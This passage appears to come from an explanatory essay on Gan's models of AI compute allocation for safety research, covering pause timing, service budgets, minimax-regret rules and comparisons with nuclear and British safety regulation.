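These figures assume that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings stay useful. But stronger AI models might help researchers learn faster, and methods developed for early models might not work on later ones. Gan tested both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the research chips move to safety work.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Cut in catastrophe risk, starting at once | Cut, starting in the best month |
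|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value. Even then it gains three percentage points, so a laboratory that doesn't know which row describes its situation loses little by pausing at once. The loss in value of early knowledge is a more serious problem, with a drop of about 16 points when productivity stays the same.

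A legal limit on monthly hazard can delay the pause further. Under the assumptions in the last row and a limit of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. If the laboratory paused earlier, it wouldn't have enough useful knowledge to keep the final models under the limit, and if it paused later, it would break the limit before the pause began.

The formula also ignores the chips that a laboratory accumulates while it waits. With m = 0, a pause only does harm in the formula. But when Gan let computing power keep growing, a 12-month pause at the start lowered the risk by 4.7 points even though safety research achieved nothing, because the laboratory resumed with four times as much computing power and passed through the dangerous stages faster. This result is weak support for pausing, since it assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If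 it does, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the gain or raise the risk.

### Who should give up the computing power?

A laboratory can also do more safety research without stopping development by taking chips from another use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether those chips should come from customers or from capability research. The regulator in this version minimizes the risk of catastrophe under a *service budget*, a limit on how much service customers may lose. The main budget is 11.5% of the service customers would have received during the 18 months of full-speed development. That equals about two months of average service, or less than 0.4% of the service they would receive over five years.

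Taking chips from customers immediately reduces the service they get but doesn't delay development. If the chips come from capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. Each percentage point of computing power taken from research delays the end of development by 0.11 months, or about three days. This gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage, so taking a point from research cuts hazard by 25% more than taking a point from customers.

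Once development ends, the laboratory could use its capability research chips to serve customers. The delay also postpones this gain, but only if customers can use the extra chips. The table compares the options when safety research already gets 14.8% of computing power, the largest constant share that can be taken from customer service within the budget. Service is measured in the model's own units, and the whole budget is 3.61 units.

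| Source of one more percentage point | Cut in cumulative hazard | Service lost | Cut per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking computing power for safety from customers costs less than taking it from capability research if customers can use more than 63.5% of all computing power after development ends. Customers get 45% before development ends and could get at most 95% afterward, so the threshold is a little over a third of the way up that range. If they can use none of the chips freed when development ends, taking the computing power from capability research costs less.

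The first row gives the shadow price of the service budget when customers pay. At that shadow price, raising the budget from 11.5% to 12.5% would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1.1 percentage points. The first 11.5% lowered it by an average of 1.5 points per percentage point of service. The 12-month deadline has a shadow price of zero here because no policy in these two cases delays development by more than 5.5 months.

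The larger the budget, the stronger the case for taking chips from research, because customers give up increasingly valuable uses as they lose more chips. Once the budget exceeds 30.2% of service, taking the next chip from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything the research frees.

### What do Anthropic's accounts show?

The answer also depends on the share of computing power that capability research uses to begin with. The larger that share, the less time a laboratory loses by giving up one percentage point of it. In Gan's model, if research uses more than 64% of computing power at full speed, taking some from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however many chips customers could use later. The 64% is research's share before development ends, while the 63.5% threshold, which happens to be close, is the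 customers' share afterward.

Gan compares the 64% with Anthropic's IPO prospectus. On Gan's reading, at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Gan concludes that extra safety work at such a company should come from slowing capability research, since its customers already want more service than it can supply.

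The accounts don't establish this, because the 73% also includes free users, the company's internal use of its models, and safety research. If those made up more than nine percentage points, capability research would be below 64%. Gan acknowledges this possibility, which is quite plausible for a company with a free chatbot and thousands of employees who use its models. Such shares also change quickly. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and about half in 2025.

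Evidence about prices more strongly supports taking the chips from capability research. Gan assumes that quadrupling the service customers receive doubles its value to them. A 2025 study of the market for language models found that when the price falls by 1%, customers increase their purchases by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. Under standard pricing assumptions, this means that extra service loses value much faster than Gan assumes. A deep cut in service would then hurt customers badly, and the chips should come from research in every case. But businesses need time to find new uses for cheaper AI, so their long-run response could be much larger.

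### Why does early safety research protect more?

The timing of the laboratory's safety research matters more than who gives up resources for it, at least under the main assumptions. The table shows three ways for customers to give up the same 11.5% of service. In all three, capability research keeps half of the computing power, so nothing is delayed.

| Schedule for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
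|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 75% |
| 14.8% of computing power throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at the start, falling in steps to 5% by month 15 | 51.0% |

Better timing alone lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points. If the laboratory can also take chips from capability research, the best schedule lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 points. Taking chips from research matters more when research starts with a larger share of computing power. If that share is 65% and customers cannot use the freed chips, allowing cuts to research lowers the risk by a further 8.5 points.

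Early safety research protects against almost all the danger, three-quarters of which comes in the last three months. It also takes less service away from customers. A tenth of the laboratory's computing power provides much less service in month 1 than in month 18, because the laboratory has few chips at the start and its models are less useful.

The second advantage depends partly on the assumption in Gan's equations that safety research progresses according to its share of computing power. Under this assumption, 10% of a small cluster produces as much progress as 10% of a cluster eight times the size. If safety researchers learned more with more chips, waiting for a larger cluster would be more attractive, though early research would still protect against more of the danger.

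Gan also ran a milder case in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The best schedule lowers it to 14%. This case isn't an independent test of the policy, because Gan scaled every hazard down by the same factor and kept the productivity of safety research unchanged. As a result, the policy removes almost half of the cumulative hazard in both cases.

### How much depends on unmeasured numbers?

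Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Researchers can count the flaws they find or the tests a model passes, but they have no way to convert those counts into m. Gan's value of m rests on the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The project calls its proposals "tentative," and it gave the 40% figure for a system of outside risk assessments, which Gan chose to treat as a one-year pause.

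This judgment strongly affects the results. If the one-year pause would lower the risk to 30%, the best schedule for customer-funded safety leaves a 43% chance of catastrophe. If the pause would lower it only to 50%, the same budget leaves 58%.

The case for an early pause doesn't need a good estimate of m. With the other numbers held fixed, the first month of a pause at the start would still lower the risk if safety research were only 2% as productive as assumed, because waiting is almost harmless at that stage. In month 15, a pause lowers the risk only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, so the case for a late pause does depend on a good estimate.

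Whether to take the chips from capability research or from customers is less certain. If productivity is a tenth of what was assumed, slowing capability research reduces the hazard less than taking chips from customers does, because dangerous models run for longer and safety researchers learn little in the extra time. The 63.5% threshold falls to 38.2%, and the chips should come from customers even if customers could never use the ones that research would free.

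Safety research can also advance capabilities. Making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and work on detecting errors can show researchers how to train a stronger model. A law requiring a fixed share of computing power for safety would give developers a reason to label such work as safety. The prospectus describes Anthropic's computing power as a single pool that the company doesn't plan by individual workload. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety rests on best-effort labels for one week. An auditor would need better records to enforce the required share.

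### Choosing a rule before anyone knows what works

Gan uses *minimax regret* to choose a rule for a regulator who must set one before learning how productive safety research is. A rule's regret is how much worse it does than the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. Minimax regret selects the rule whose largest regret across the possible levels of productivity is smallest. Unlike choosing the rule with the lowest average risk, this doesn't require assigning a probability to each level.

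Take two invented rules and their chances of catastrophe:

| | If safety research works well | If it works badly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20% | 60% | 5 points |
| Rule B | 30% | 55% | 10 points |

Rule A is 5 points worse than Rule B if research works badly, and Rule B is 10 points worse than Rule A if research works well. Minimax regret therefore selects Rule A. A regulator who looked only at the worst outcome would select Rule B, because its worst outcome is 55%, compared with 60% for Rule A.

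Gan compared 11,804 ways of dividing computing power into fixed shares across 13 versions of how safety research might work. The chosen rule had to stay within the service budget in all 13. If customers can use all the freed chips, the rule allocates 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The table shows how it performs in five of the versions.

| How safety research turns out | Risk at full speed | Risk under the rule | Regret |
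|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |
| Improves with more chips and also advances capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 points |

In this comparison, a regulator loses almost nothing by not knowing how productive safety research is. With a fixed budget, the best rule is to spend all of it on safety, whether each chip achieves a lot or a little. There is regret only when safety research also advances capability. Development then goes faster and customers lose less service, so a regulator who had known this could have fit more safety research within the same budget.

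Gan finds that learning whether safety research advances capability would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether that research has low productivity wouldn't reduce it at all. Productivity has little effect on how a regulator should divide a fixed budget, but it still affects how large the budget should be and, as in Gan's earlier model, how much service customers have to give up.

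A rule with low regret can still leave a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the rule has zero regret because no other split of the budget does better, but the chance of catastrophe is still 97%. A regulator in that position should question the budget instead of adjusting the shares.

The rule that minimax regret selects depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. All 13 versions use the same assumption about how customers value service, although changing it can reverse the answer about whether capability research or customers should give up chips. No version sets the productivity of safety research below a quarter of its assumed value, so they exclude the cases in which slowing capability research removes less hazard than taking chips from customers. Adding a rule to the list can also change the choice between two others, because regret is measured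 against the best rule available. A regulator who uses minimax regret should publish all the rules and possibilities it considered, and check whether a few plausible additions change the result.

### Marginal tests in nuclear power and British law

Nuclear regulators have a unit of harm that AI regulators lack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses person-rems, the total radiation dose across everyone exposed, to measure how much radiation exposure a safety improvement would prevent. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. In 1995, the commission valued avoiding one person-rem at $2,000. It multiplied $3 million, the value it used for a statistical life, by a risk of about 7 in 10,000 that one rem causes a death or comparable harm, then rounded the result. It has since raised the figure to $5,200, mainly because it adopted a higher value of a statistical life.

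An engineer can apply this price to one filter at a time, without considering the plant's total safety record. A $1 million filter that prevents 400 person-rems costs $2,500 per person-rem prevented and passes the test. If the plant already has good filters and another $1 million filter would prevent only 100 person-rems, that filter costs $10,000 per person-rem prevented and fails.

The commission applies this test only to improvements beyond what it considers adequate protection, which plants must provide whatever the cost. A frontier AI law could use the same structure, with a fixed minimum for weight security and a marginal test for additional audits. But the price per person-rem works because regulators assume that each rem adds the same risk wherever it occurs. AI regulators have no comparable unit. They could set a price for each serious flaw that an audit finds, but the harm from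 those flaws could range from none to catastrophic.

British law can require a safety measure even if it costs somewhat more than its expected benefit. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable." Since a 1949 case about a coal miner killed by a collapsing roadway, courts have interpreted this to mean that an employer can refuse a measure only if its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, hasn't set a fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but its guidance mentions factors from about 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones.

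Suppose the catastrophe would cost $30 billion in the example of the developer choosing between testing and weight security. A million dollars of safety spending then pays for itself if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least 33 in a million. Only the first million spent on testing and the first million spent on security do so, and the developer would spend $2 million. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to continue in the same order and buy everything that cuts the probability by at least 11 in a million, for a total of $7 million.

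A disproportion factor makes sense when regulators suspect that they have underestimated the harm, or when the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who pay to reduce it. Both are plausible for frontier AI. But the factor doesn't increase a fixed budget. If a regulator uses it to justify one expensive measure without comparing the alternatives, the developer may have to give up a cheaper measure that would have removed more risk.
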